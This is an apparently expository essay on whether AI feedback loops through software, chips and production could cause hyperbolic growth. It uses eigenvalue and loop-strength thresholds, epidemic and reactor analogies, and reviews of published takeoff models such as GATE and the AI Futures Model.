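$$\dot g_i = \beta_i\, g_i \left[(Fg)_i - g_i\right].$$

Each sector's growth rate moves towards $(Fg)_i$, the level that the other sectors can support, at speed $\beta_i g_i$. The closest equivalent of a generation is the time $1/(\beta_i g_i)$, which gets shorter as growth speeds up. With a β of 1, it is two years at 50 percent annual growth and one year at 100 percent. A disease would behave this way if people became infectious sooner as cases rose. Each generation raises the growth rates and takes less time than the one before, so infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.

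This part of the model deserves the most doubt. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines feedback in separate rounds, each of which takes some time. If rounds have a minimum length, the system completes only finitely many before any date, so it cannot reach infinity, however much it grows per round. For example, adding the square of the current level each round would give hyperbolic growth as a differential equation, but with rounds of fixed length it gives a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the level grows exponentially. The system can reach infinity in finite time only if the durations of the rounds have a finite sum. Durations that halve each round do, but durations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not. If training a model or building a chip factory takes a minimum amount of time, "above 1" means acceleration, and the date on which the equations reach infinity has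 no physical meaning.

The entries of a next-generation matrix also differ from those of the feedback matrix F in that an epidemiologist can, in principle, count the people one patient infects, while an entry of F is a ratio of elasticities. Adding up a column of a next-generation matrix gives a meaningful total. The same sum in F has no meaning, because it mixes percentages of different technologies and changes if an analyst measures one of them on another scale.

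Finally, R0 describes the start of an outbreak, while the growth model's threshold is the same at every level of technology because its power-law equations have fixed exponents. The spillovers may instead weaken as AI advances if, for example, AI can replace human labour only to a limited extent.

An older model comes closer to the epidemiological one. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, study how countries should divide research spending between fields. In their equations, the growth of knowledge in a field depends on the logarithm of new innovations relative to existing knowledge, and their innovation matrix Ω contains the elasticity of each field's research with respect to knowledge in every other field. Leaving out constants, the logarithms of knowledge then follow the linear equation

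$$\frac{d \ln q}{dt} = \lambda\,(\Omega - I) \ln q,$$

where q is the list of knowledge stocks and λ, here, is a speed of adjustment. This has the same form as the equation for a small outbreak, with Ω as its next-generation matrix. If Ω had a spectral radius above 1, the logarithm of knowledge would grow exponentially and knowledge doubly exponentially, without any finite date. In another innovation-network model, by Huang, the spectral radius equals the growth rate of knowledge itself, so that 1 is no threshold at all. The meaning of the eigenvalue depends on the equations around it.

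Liu and Ma rule out a takeoff by assumption. Every row of their matrix sums to 1, which makes the spectral radius exactly 1 and growth steady. They fill the matrix with citation shares from more than 36 million patents, and find that medical science, computing and semiconductors are among the fields whose knowledge matters most for long-run growth. They also present evidence that research in a field responds to earlier innovation in the fields it cites, but not to innovation in the fields that cite it. But citation shares only measure how much a field draws on each of the other fields relative to the rest. They would be the same if every spillover were twice as strong, so patent data of this kind can show where software and chips are linked, but not whether the spectral radius of the whole system is above or below 1.

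## When the joint threshold is a sum of loop strengths

The spillovers in the last few examples were illustrative numbers, and the examples didn't explain why better software should help chip research. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, it helps because AI automates part of the research. If AI does a tenth of the work in a sector, for example, better AI adds to the sector's workforce. The strength of the link depends on the share of the work that AI does, and there is no link if AI does none.

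All sectors draw on the same AI labour, so every feedback loop passes through one quantity. The matrix test therefore reduces to adding up the strengths of the loops, and growth is hyperbolic if the sum is more than 1.

### How automation creates a link

Suppose that the work in sector i consists of many tasks and that AI does a fraction $f_i$ of them, the automation share. A standard way to combine the tasks gives an effective amount of work

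$$E_i = L_i^{1-f_i}\, M^{f_i},$$

where $L_i$ is human labour and M is AI labour. The elasticity of the work with respect to AI labour is the automation share. If AI does 10 percent of the tasks, twice as much AI labour raises $E_i$ by about 7 percent, because people still have to do the other 90 percent.

AI labour M is the product of software quality S, chip quality H, and the number of chips. The number of chips grows in proportion to the economy's capital K, so $M = S H K$ up to a constant. A one percent increase in any of the three raises AI labour by one percent in every sector.

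Technology eventually improves by r percent for each one percent of extra research effort. One percent more AI labour therefore eventually improves software by $f_S r_S$ percent, chips by $f_H r_H$ percent, and general technology A, which raises the productivity of the whole economy, by $f_A r_A$ percent.

Capital takes one more step. Let output be $Y = A K^{\alpha} E_Y^{1-\alpha}$, where α is capital's share of income. If people invest a constant share of output, capital grows as fast as output in the long run, and with a constant human workforce

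$$g_K = g_A + \alpha\, g_K + (1-\alpha) f_Y\, g_M, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_K = f_Y\, g_M + \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}.$$

The division by 1 − α appears because better technology raises output, some of that output becomes capital, and the added capital raises output again. When α is 0.4, a one percent improvement in technology eventually raises capital by about 1.67 percent. Since $g_A$ is $f_A r_A g_M$, one percent more AI labour raises capital by $f_Y + f_A r_A/(1-\alpha)$ percent.

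### One hub and one eigenvalue

With the rows and columns in the order software, chips, capital, the feedback matrix is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} f_S r_S \\ f_H r_H \\ f_Y + \dfrac{f_A r_A}{1-\alpha} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying a column by a row in this way gives an outer product, whose columns are all the same here. General technology does not need its own row because it affects AI labour only through capital.

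To see what the matrix does, apply it to any list of growth rates. The row (1 1 1) adds them up, which gives the growth rate of AI labour, and the column then distributes the response among the three sectors. The response always has the same proportions, whichever sector grew first. Applying the matrix again multiplies everything by the sum of the column, so this sum is the largest eigenvalue, and the other two eigenvalues are zero. The condition for hyperbolic growth is therefore

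$$f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + \frac{f_A r_A}{1-\alpha} > 1.$$

Each term is the strength of one loop. The first runs from AI labour through production and investment back to more chips, the second through software research and the third through chip research. The fourth runs through general research, which makes the economy richer and so able to buy more chips. Forethought's chip production loop has no separate term because chips are a kind of output in this model, so automated chip factories count towards $f_Y$.

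The first term has no r because capital doesn't get harder to accumulate the way ideas get harder to find. If AI did every task in production and nothing in research, the sum would be 1. Output would then be proportional to capital and grow at a constant rate, and automating any research as well would make growth hyperbolic.

The sum does not depend on how an analyst divides the system into sectors. Suppose that all loops pass through a common point, the hub. In the mix of growth rates that belongs to the largest eigenvalue λ, each step of a loop multiplies by the strength of a link and divides by λ. What comes back to the hub must equal what left it, so

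$$1 = \sum_k \frac{\ell_k}{\lambda^{n_k}},$$

where $\ell_k$ is the strength of loop k and $n_k$ its number of steps. If the strengths add up to more than 1, λ has to be above 1 to bring the sum back down. Giving general technology a separate row lengthens its loop and changes λ slightly, but λ still crosses 1 at the same point.

The strengths of loops that don't share a hub can't simply be added. The two-group matrix with self-terms of 0.7 and 0.6 has three loops, one inside each group and one of strength 0.15 through both. Their strengths add up to 1.45, but the spectral radius is only 1.04. The two inner loops have no group in common, so the correct test subtracts the product of their strengths, 0.42. The result is 1.03, just above 1.

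### Epidemics and reactors with a single entry point

The same simplification occurs in an epidemic with proportionate mixing, where everyone meets members of each group in proportion to the number of contacts that group makes. *The Final Size of a Serious Epidemic* uses a two-group model of this kind and gives a formula for each group's share of all contacts. Suppose group 1 is a fifth of the population and has four times as many contacts per person as group 2, which is everyone else. Group 1 then makes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units of contact and group 2 makes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so half of all contacts are with each group, and half of all new infections occur in each.

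If an infected member of group 1 causes 1.8 new cases and an infected member of group 2 causes 0.45, the next-generation matrix is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.225 \\ 0.9 & 0.225 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both self-terms are below 1, but their sum, R0, is 1.125. R0 is also the average number of cases a newly infected person causes, when that person is equally likely to belong to either group. The pool of contacts is the hub, as AI labour is in the growth model.

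A disease with several infectious stages can have the same structure. In *Beyond the peak*, a model of Covid-19 in Italy, every newly infected person enters the same latent stage and then moves on to one or more of three infectious stages, so only one row of the next-generation matrix has nonzero entries. R0 is the sum, over the three infectious stages, of the probability of reaching a stage times the number of infections a person causes in it. *Petri nets in epidemiology* gives the general rule that if a next-generation matrix is an outer product, the sum of its diagonal entries equals the sum of the strengths of all loops that pass through the infection step once.

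In a reactor, the entry point is the energy at which neutrons appear. Practically all neutrons from fission are fast, including those from fissions that slow neutrons cause. Let $y_1$ be the average number of fission neutrons that a neutron produces while it is still fast, p the probability that it slows down before anything absorbs it, and $y_2$ the average number that a slow neutron produces. If no neutrons leak out, the next-generation matrix for fast and slow neutrons is

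$$K = \begin{pmatrix} y_1 + p\,y_2 & y_2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = y_1 + p\,y_2.$$

The second row is zero because fission produces no slow neutrons. With illustrative values of 0.25 for $y_1$, 0.6 for p and 1.4 for $y_2$, k is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. Neither route reaches 1 alone, but their contributions add because both start and end with a fast neutron.

In Avery's coupled reactors, the groups are places rather than energies, and most new neutrons appear in the same core as the fission that released them. The factors of the Deuterium Critical Assembly's two cores add up to about 1.80, but the joint factor is 1.020. The sum is correct only if the groups share a common pool. For AI, this means that better software, better chips and more chips must all be equally useful in every sector.

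### Four loops below 1 that add up to just over 1

To put numbers into the condition, Davidson and colleagues set the returns to research at about 1 for software, 5 for chip hardware and 0.32 for general research, and labour's share of income, 1 − α, at 0.6. Suppose AI does 20 percent of the tasks in production, 40 percent in software research, 6 percent in hardware research and 20 percent in general research.

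| Loop through | Automation share | Multiplied by | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and investment | 0.20 | 1 | 0.200 |
| Software research | 0.40 | 1 | 0.400 |
| Hardware research | 0.06 | 5 | 0.300 |
| General research | 0.20 | 0.32/0.6 = 0.533 | 0.107 |
| Total | | | 1.007 |

Each loop has less than half the strength it would need to sustain hyperbolic growth alone. The three strongest add up to 0.9, so no three loops together reach the threshold of 1. The 6 percent of hardware research contributes almost three times as much as the 20 percent of general research.

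If the loop strengths summed to 1.007, growth would accelerate too slowly for an observer to call it an explosion. With diminishing returns β equal to 1 in every row, the common growth rate would rise each year by 0.0067 times its square, and it would take 150 years to go from 50 percent to 100 percent a year.

The sum of loop strengths can give the wrong answer when advances don't feed a common pool. Suppose that software advances help fully with further software research but only half as much with everything else, perhaps because developers train their models mainly on AI research tasks. The first column of the feedback matrix then becomes 0.4, 0.15 and 0.153, while the other two columns stay at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.307. The diagonal still adds up to 1.007, but the largest eigenvalue is only 0.87, which is below the threshold of 1.

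### Where the returns to research come from

The figure of 5 for hardware comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They find that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s. Research effort grew about 6.7 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, while density doubled roughly every two years, or about 35 percent a year. Dividing 35 by 6.7 gives an r of about 5, and its inverse, about 0.2, is the β they report.

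This β is small, even though the paper is famous for showing that ideas get harder to find. Chip research got much harder, but chip density grew about five times as fast as research effort. In the economy as a whole, total factor productivity rose slowly while research effort rose fast. The calibration's 0.32 for general research corresponds to a β of about 3.1.

Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of college graduates. For chips, they add up the spending of more than 35 multinational companies, weighting each company's by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less skilled, so graduate wages may understate how fast the wage of a researcher of a given skill has risen. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), they repeat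 the calculation with wages that rise one percentage point faster each year, and again with output per person in place of wages.

The β for transistor density stays at 0.2 in both cases, rounded to one decimal place. But research productivity falls by 5.8 and 5.6 percent a year in the two cases, which corresponds to an r of about 6. For the aggregate economy, β drops to 2.5 or 2.6, and r rises to about 0.4. This rise hardly affects the condition, because r is still small and has a weight of 1/0.6.

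A larger change comes from measuring progress by the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity (its output relative to all its inputs, including labour and machines), which gives a β of 0.3 and an r of about 3.3. The hub model needs a measure in which one percent better chips means one percent more AI labour, and transistor density may not have this property. If the computation that AI gets from a chip rose only with the square root of density, r would be 2.5.

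For software, the calibration relies on *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) of methods for estimating r. Their most detailed software example is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measure how much less computation a newer version needs to play as well as an older one, from 2013 to 2024, and estimate an r of 0.825, somewhat less than the calibration's "about 1". Their estimates for other kinds of software have wide 90 percent intervals.

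Erdil and colleagues also point out that the simple division used above is exact only if effort and technology have both been growing at constant rates for long enough. In a young field, progress may be fast because researchers have not yet used up the easy ideas, but dividing the growth rates attributes all of that progress to rising effort. A team of constant size that keeps improving its program would appear to have an infinite r. For chess, the division gives a higher figure than the better methods do.

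They also doubt the input data. Often, no available measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. They warn that the data may also omit inputs, such as discoveries in neighbouring fields or the computing power researchers use for experiments. If an omitted input has grown faster than the measured ones, the estimate of r is too high.

This problem also affects hardware. Chip designers have had better and better computers and design software for decades. If Bloom and colleagues' r of 5 includes some of that help, it already includes part of the feedback from computing to chip research, and the formula may count that feedback twice.

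Davidson and colleagues treat their value for software as uncertain. They mention estimates between 1.2 and 1.8, which would lower the automation needed in software research alone from about 100 percent to between 83 and 56 percent. With a value of 0.825, even fully automating software research would not be enough by itself.

### How much automation the threshold requires

If AI does the same share f of the tasks in all four sectors, the condition becomes f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.533) > 1, or f above about 13 percent. Similar calculations apply if AI works in only some of the sectors. The first column below gives Davidson and colleagues' thresholds. The other columns replace the hardware figure of 5 with the 3.3 from total factor productivity or with 1, the same value as for software.

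| Sectors with equal automation | Hardware r = 5 | Hardware r = 3.3 | Hardware r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 13% | 17% | 28% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 23% | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 30% | 100% |
| Software research only | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

Hardware accounts for two thirds of the total in the first row, so the low thresholds depend heavily on it. The worked case is even more sensitive, since its total falls below 1 if the hardware r is 4.8 instead of 5, and drops to 0.9 if it is 3.3. The qualitative result is less sensitive. Even if hardware research has no better returns than software research, automating 28 percent of the tasks everywhere would be enough, while software research alone would need almost complete automation.

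These percentages are values of f, which measures how strongly a sector's work responds to more AI labour. A factory or laboratory would therefore not necessarily cross the threshold by handing AI 13 percent of its work. Many small tasks that AI can do in seconds contribute little if most of the time and money goes to something else.

Partial automation raises growth even below the threshold. If the human workforce grows at a constant rate and AI does a share f of all tasks, every sector grows (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53f) times as fast as it would without automation. The factor 1 − f is the share of tasks people still do, and dividing by 1 − 7.53f accounts for the loops multiplying the effect of workforce growth. Growth doubles when f is about 7 percent, slightly below the 8 percent automation everywhere that Davidson and colleagues report. At 12 percent, growth is about nine times as fast as without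 automation.

The condition depends only on the ratio r, so it cannot give dates. A sector whose research exponent η and diminishing returns β are both twice as large has the same r but responds to changes twice as fast. To get dates, modellers have to choose β separately and set the starting growth rates. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to recent trends in AI progress, AI does all of software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, and the solution reaches infinity within about six years.

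This scenario depends less on hardware than the thresholds do. The loop strengths add up to 1 + 0.05 × 6.533, or about 1.33, and to 1.24 if hardware's r is 3.3. The software estimate matters more. With the chess value of 0.825 for software, the total is 1.15 if hardware's r is 5 and 0.95 if it is 1. The six-year figure also assumes particular starting growth rates and values of β, and that AI takes over all software research at the outset.

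Two further simulations assume automation of 15 and 20 percent in every sector. The paper's text and the note to its figure pair the two resulting dates with opposite cases. The 20 percent case must reach infinity first because every loop in it is stronger, and its loops add up to about 1.5, compared with 1.13 for the 15 percent case.

### Capability as the hub

Cunningham and colleagues also arrive at a sum, with AI capability C as the hub instead of AI labour. Their letters have different meanings from those above. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency A, training compute T (the computing power used to train a model) and data D. Progress in algorithms, written $\dot A$, depends on human researchers, on existing algorithms, on capability, and on two further kinds of computing power, E for experiments and K for running AI systems that do research. Output Y depends on capability and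 pays for computing power and data. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}} \;+\; \varepsilon_{Y,C}\left(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}\right) \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}\left(\varepsilon_{\dot A,E}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,K}\right)}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}} \;>\; 1,$$

where each ε is the elasticity of its first subscript with respect to its second.

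The first term is the software loop and corresponds to $f_S r_S$. Its denominator contains the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, and $1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ is the same quantity as β in the earlier equations. If AI had no effect on output, only this term would remain.

The second term contains two economic loops that do not involve algorithms, one through training compute and one through data. If this term were above 1, AI could accelerate even without better algorithms.

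The third term combines economic growth with software research. Extra output buys more computing power for experiments and for AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms and so raises capability. The response of output to capability, $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$, appears in both economic terms, so an error in it changes two of the three terms.

Suppose, for illustration, that capability responds to algorithms with an elasticity of 0.5, and that output responds to capability with an elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ of 0.5. Suppose also that algorithmic progress responds to capability with an elasticity of 0.4, to existing algorithms with 0.5, and to the two kinds of research compute with a combined 0.5, and that capability responds to training compute and data with a combined 0.8. The three terms are then 0.40, 0.40 and 0.25, which sum to 1.05. If $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ were half as large, the sum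 would be 0.725.

The matrix behind this formula has five rows, one for each accumulating stock: algorithms, data and three kinds of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call it a feedback matrix, but its entries are the elasticities of each stock's rate of increase, so it is an exponent matrix in the terms used earlier. In the illustration, its largest eigenvalue is 1.03, while the loop strengths sum to 1.05. As in the other examples, the sum and the eigenvalue cross 1 at the same point, because every loop passes through capability once algorithms' direct effect on themselves is moved into the denominator.

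That step requires $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ to be below 1. Otherwise, algorithmic progress would accelerate without help from AI, the denominator would be negative, and the formula could wrongly put the system below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that a one percent rise in output leads to one percent more investment in each kind of computing power and one percent more new data.

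Output can mean the output of the whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. The company version does not require AI to noticeably affect national output, because a firm whose better models bring in more revenue can buy more chips, as long as its purchases do not push up chip prices much. The two versions would need different estimates of $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$, since a company's revenue can rise much faster with capability than national output does.

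The three-channel formula leaves out chip research, so it has no equivalent of the largest term in Davidson and colleagues' calibration. Extra money buys more computing power in this formula, but AI never makes the chips better. The total could therefore be below 1 here and above 1 in a model that included the chip technology loop.

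## Takeoff models that add the loops in stages or simulate them

A threshold formula shows only whether the loops together are strong enough to sustain acceleration. Most people who forecast an AI takeoff also want to know what happens first, and when. Some describe the order in which AI will take over each kind of work, and others simulate AI and the economy year by year. Neither group computes an eigenvalue, but both have to decide how the loops combine, and a reader can often work out whether the result would pass the matrix test.

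### Forethought's three stages

Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, chip technology second and chip production last. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can use their own researchers' work as training data. Much of chip research relies on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and its experiments are physical. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. Until AI takes over chip technology or chip production, people continue that work at a pace that does not depend on AI. Each loop keeps running after the next one starts.

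Forethought roughly estimates the probability that progress would accelerate once AI does all the work in each loop, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation or conflict. The last column shows how far each loop could raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Returns r after full automation | Accelerates alone | Accelerates together with earlier loops | Room for growth |
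|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1 | 50% | | $10^{12}$ |
| Chip technology | about 4 | 65% | 75% | $10^{6}$ |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% | $10^{5}$ |

The probabilities rest on the estimates of r in Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which the three call a rough research note. For software, they cite measured gains in efficiency, which give an r of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.4 for image classifiers and 3.5 for problem solvers, and they settle on about 1. For chip technology, they start from an r of about 5 for all research inputs and lower it to 3 by assuming that thinking work makes up 60 percent of those inputs. They then double it to 6, because better chips also let developers train more capable models, and reduce that to about 4, because the easiest improvements run out first. The 65 percent probability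 is low for an estimate so far above 1, partly because it reflects the views of experts who think that current chip technology is close to its limits.

The estimate of r for chip production rests on an argument instead of data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in robot technology raises r above 1. It could fall again if raw materials become harder to extract.

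Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill combine the loops by adding their r values and checking whether the total exceeds 1. This total is the sum of loop strengths with every automation share set to 1.

Forethought's figures leave little room for a joint takeoff of loops that are each too weak alone. These r values can't be negative, so their sum exceeds 1 whenever one of them does. The chance that software and chip technology accelerate together must therefore be at least 65 percent, the chance for chip technology alone. Forethought puts it at 75 percent, so at most 10 percentage points can come from cases in which both loops are below 1 and their sum is above it. The third stage also leaves at most 10 points, because the chance is 80 percent for chip production alone and 90 percent for all three loops together. If the loops' strengths were independent, the chance that software or chip technology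 exceeds 1 alone would be 82.5 percent. The 75 percent figure therefore makes sense only if strong loops tend to go together. The research note gives a reason to expect this, which is that all the loops are weak if extra intelligence does little for research.

In the four loops that add up to 1.007, AI does only part of the work. Forethought's stages skip this period of partial automation. A loop with an r of 4 has a strength of only 0.6 when AI does 15 percent of its work. But software, with an r of 1, and chip technology, with an r of 4, reach a combined strength of 1.05 when AI does 45 percent of software research and 15 percent of chip research. A joint takeoff could therefore begin before AI has completed even the first stage.

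Forethought describes three plausible scenarios. In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops are not strong enough on their own, and a takeoff also needs AI and robots to build the chips. The takeoff starts at about the pace of progress in 2020 to 2024. In the bumpy scenario, software takes off but slows down after about a thousandfold improvement, and the chip loops follow slowly. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips. This makes the speed of one loop depend on another, which a sum of r values cannot represent.

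### Davidson's simulation of 2023

Tom Davidson, a co-author of the research note, had already simulated the loops in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The main quantity in his compute-centric model is the effective compute that developers use to train their largest AI system. In the model, a system trained with more effective compute can do more of the tasks people do today.

Two numbers determine how quickly this happens. One is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task, which Davidson put at about $10^{36}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The other is the "FLOP gap", the distance between that amount and the amount at which AI begins to affect the economy noticeably. If the gap is small, a modest increase in compute takes AI from doing a few tasks to doing all of them.

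In Davidson's model, AI does a growing share of software research, hardware research and ordinary production, so all three respond to AI progress. The user sets two growth rates for AI spending, one for the early years and a faster one for once AI has proved its economic value. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to get from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them.

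### GATE, where output pays for everything

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built a later model in which spending responds as well. *GATE* (2025), the paper that sets it out, adopts Davidson's FLOP gap and his estimate of 5.2 for the returns to hardware research, which he based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. With β for diminishing returns and η for the exponent on research, as before, the main equations are

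$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = \theta_H H^{-\beta_H} R_H^{\eta_H}\Lambda_H, \qquad \frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta_S S^{-\beta_S} R_S^{\eta_S}\Lambda_S, \qquad \dot Q = I H - \delta Q.$$

H is the computation a dollar's worth of chips can do, S is software efficiency, and Q is the stock of computing power, of which 30 percent wears out each year (δ). Effective compute is Q times S. $R_H$ and $R_S$ are research budgets in dollars, and θ is a constant set to match today's rate of progress. The factor Λ falls from 1 to 0 as a technology approaches its physical ceiling. I is spending on chips minus the extra costs of expanding fast. Under the default settings, adding chips at a rate equal to the existing stock per year costs ten times as much per chip as adding them slowly.

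The share of tasks that AI can do stays near today's level until effective training compute passes about $10^{30.5}$ operations. It then rises by roughly a sixth of all tasks with each tenfold increase in compute, and reaches 100 percent at $10^{36.5}$. Models that compute for longer when people use them can do some of these tasks with less training compute.

The program searches for the plan that maximises the value of all future consumption. For each year, the plan sets how much output goes to consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and how much computing power goes to training. The human workforce grows at a fixed 0.25 percent a year, and the general productivity of the economy stays constant. Epoch left out AI's effect on general research partly because including it would often make growth hyperbolic. Future consumption would then have no upper bound,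 which makes the best plan hard to calculate.

Research in GATE runs on money instead of AI labour, so better AI speeds up software research only by raising economic output, which funds the research. Potlogea and Ho (2025) therefore conclude in *AI and explosive growth redux* that a software intelligence explosion, as usually described, is not possible in the model. Software could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000 percent.

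The matrix test is easy to apply once AI can do all tasks, because every loop passes through output. In the long run, output then grows in proportion to effective compute, and the loop strengths add up to $1 + r_H + r_S$, where the 1 comes from the loop in which output buys more chips. The paper's default exponents give $r_H = 0.14/0.0769$, or about 1.8, and $r_S = 0.14/0.32$, or about 0.44, so the sum is about 3.3. These values are well below the hardware return of 5.2 in Epoch AI's online documentation and Epoch's starting estimate of 1.25 for software, because they include Epoch's assumption that a 1 percent larger budget buys only about 0.35 percent more research labour. As chips and software approach their ceilings, both research terms shrink to zero and the sum falls to 1. Growth then settles at a constant rate, which is the plateau that Epoch expects after full automation.

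In the post announcing its *GATE* model (2025), Epoch AI reports that economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent 3 percent a year, and that enough effective compute to automate most tasks arrives within two decades even under conservative assumptions. According to Potlogea and Ho, growth under the default settings can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it can do 50 to 70 percent. They consider the 23 percent growth that the defaults produce for 2027 extremely unlikely.

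### The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler version

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models the software loop in more detail and leaves out the other loops. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running, and finally drives an intelligence explosion. The modellers set the paths of computing power and the human workforce in advance, so more capable AI does not lead to more or better chips, and the joint threshold reduces to a condition on software alone. If software falls slightly short of that condition, the model shows no self-sustaining acceleration, even if chip research would have made up the difference.

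The new model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier one. A significant reason is that, in the new model, AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. A weaker loop during partial automation can thus delay a milestone by years without changing what happens after full automation. In January 2026, the modellers added a clarification about how their forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*.

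In February 2026, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR criticises the larger model's dependence on one parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the length of coding tasks AI can handle comes more easily than the last. Changing this parameter can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. In the matrix, it affects only the software loop's link from better models to automated research.

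### Switching loops off

A modeller can test how much a loop matters by running a simulation with and without it. For the run without a chip-quality loop, the modeller has to choose whether chip quality stops improving or continues on its historical trend. Continuing the trend is the better test because it removes the feedback but keeps the progress that people would have made anyway.

| Model | Loops that respond to AI | What comes from outside | Effect of switching loops off |
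|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Software, then chip technology, then chip production | Human progress in loops AI has not yet taken over | The remaining r values decide whether progress accelerates |
| Davidson's 2023 model | Software research, hardware research, production | Growth rates of spending on AI | AI still feeds back through the other two sectors |
| *GATE* | Chip purchases, hardware and software research, all through output | Human workforce, general productivity | Fixing AI budgets in advance breaks every loop |
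| AI Futures Project | Software | Computing power, human workforce | Only outside inputs can drive acceleration |

Switching off one loop at a time shows whether the takeoff needs that loop, but not how strong the loop is. Removing any one of the four loops that add up to 1.007 prevents takeoff, so each seems responsible for all of it. With r values of 1.2 for software and 4 for chip technology, removing either one leaves the other above 1, so neither seems necessary. A modeller with three loops can instead run all eight combinations, or weaken one link gradually and record the point where acceleration stops.

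Epoch's optional add-ons come close to this kind of test. One makes investors unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do, and another reduces the benefit they expect from research. Together they lower initial spending on AI from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. When Potlogea and Ho also assume that workers cannot move to other tasks, growth is still 12 percent a year once AI can do 40 percent of tasks. They report this growth figure only for all three add-ons together, so we can't tell which one slows the economy most.

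### What a simulation adds and what it hides

A simulation includes starting values, delays and expansion costs, which the condition on loop strengths leaves out, so it can show whether acceleration takes five years or fifty. It can also let automation rise over time, while the condition takes the automation shares as given.

Simulations can also let the share of output invested change over time. In GATE, huge sums go into chips years before AI produces much, because the investment plan accounts for the later benefits. This shift speeds up the growth of computing power even if the loops are too weak to sustain the faster growth. A burst of growth in a simulation can therefore come from a one-time reallocation, and the growth curve alone doesn't show whether the loops could sustain it.

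The model's defaults imply that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate plan. Potlogea and Ho list possible reasons for the mismatch, such as firms capturing only part of AI's benefits, fear of regulation and errors in the model, but find it hard to say which matters most. By contrast, in a sum of four terms, a reader can see which term is too large. METR makes a similar complaint about the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. It notes that complex models can be more accurate but also more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand.

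A simulation also has numerical errors. GATE's program improves its plan step by step and can stop at a plan that is not the best one. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the parameters slightly and check whether the outcome changes a lot.

### Reading a spectral radius off a simulation

Small changes of this kind can also recover the feedback matrix. Pause the simulation at some date, raise one stock by 1 percent, and record how much the growth rate of every stock changes in the next step. Repeat this for each stock. If $J_{ij}$ is the percentage change in the growth rate of stock i after a 1 percent increase in stock j, then

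$$\beta_i = -J_{ii}, \qquad F_{ij} = \frac{J_{ij}}{-J_{ii}} \quad (i \neq j),$$

and the largest eigenvalue of F is the effective spectral radius at that date.

In the earlier example with software and chips, 1 percent better software lowers the growth rate of software by 1 percent (from 50 to 49.5 percent a year, say) and raises that of chips by 0.5 percent. 1 percent better chips raise the growth rate of software by 0.5 percent and lower their own by 0.2 percent. The division gives the same feedback matrix as before, with a spectral radius of 1.12, without using the equations. If an increase in a stock raises its own growth rate, the division no longer works, but the result is already clear because that stock accelerates without help from the others.

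Depreciation makes the net growth rate of computing power more sensitive to every stock by the same factor, and the division in this calculation cancels that factor. GATE's cost of fast expansion cancels in the same way. Both change how quickly the system responds but not its threshold.

The method can find drags that don't show up in the list of parameters. GATE's default β for chips is 0.077, but the model also has a ceiling on chip quality, at 100,000 times the starting level. Because of this ceiling, which enters through the factor Λ, 1 percent better chips reduce the growth rate of chip quality by another 0.087 percent at the start of the simulation. That raises the effective β to 0.164 and lowers the returns to hardware research from 1.8 to about 0.85. The returns to software research fall from 0.44 to about 0.33. If AI could already do every task, the loops would add up to about 2.2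 instead of 3.3. Once both technologies were halfway to their ceilings on a logarithmic scale, the sum would be 1.8. Both sums are above the threshold, but by much less than the parameters alone would imply.

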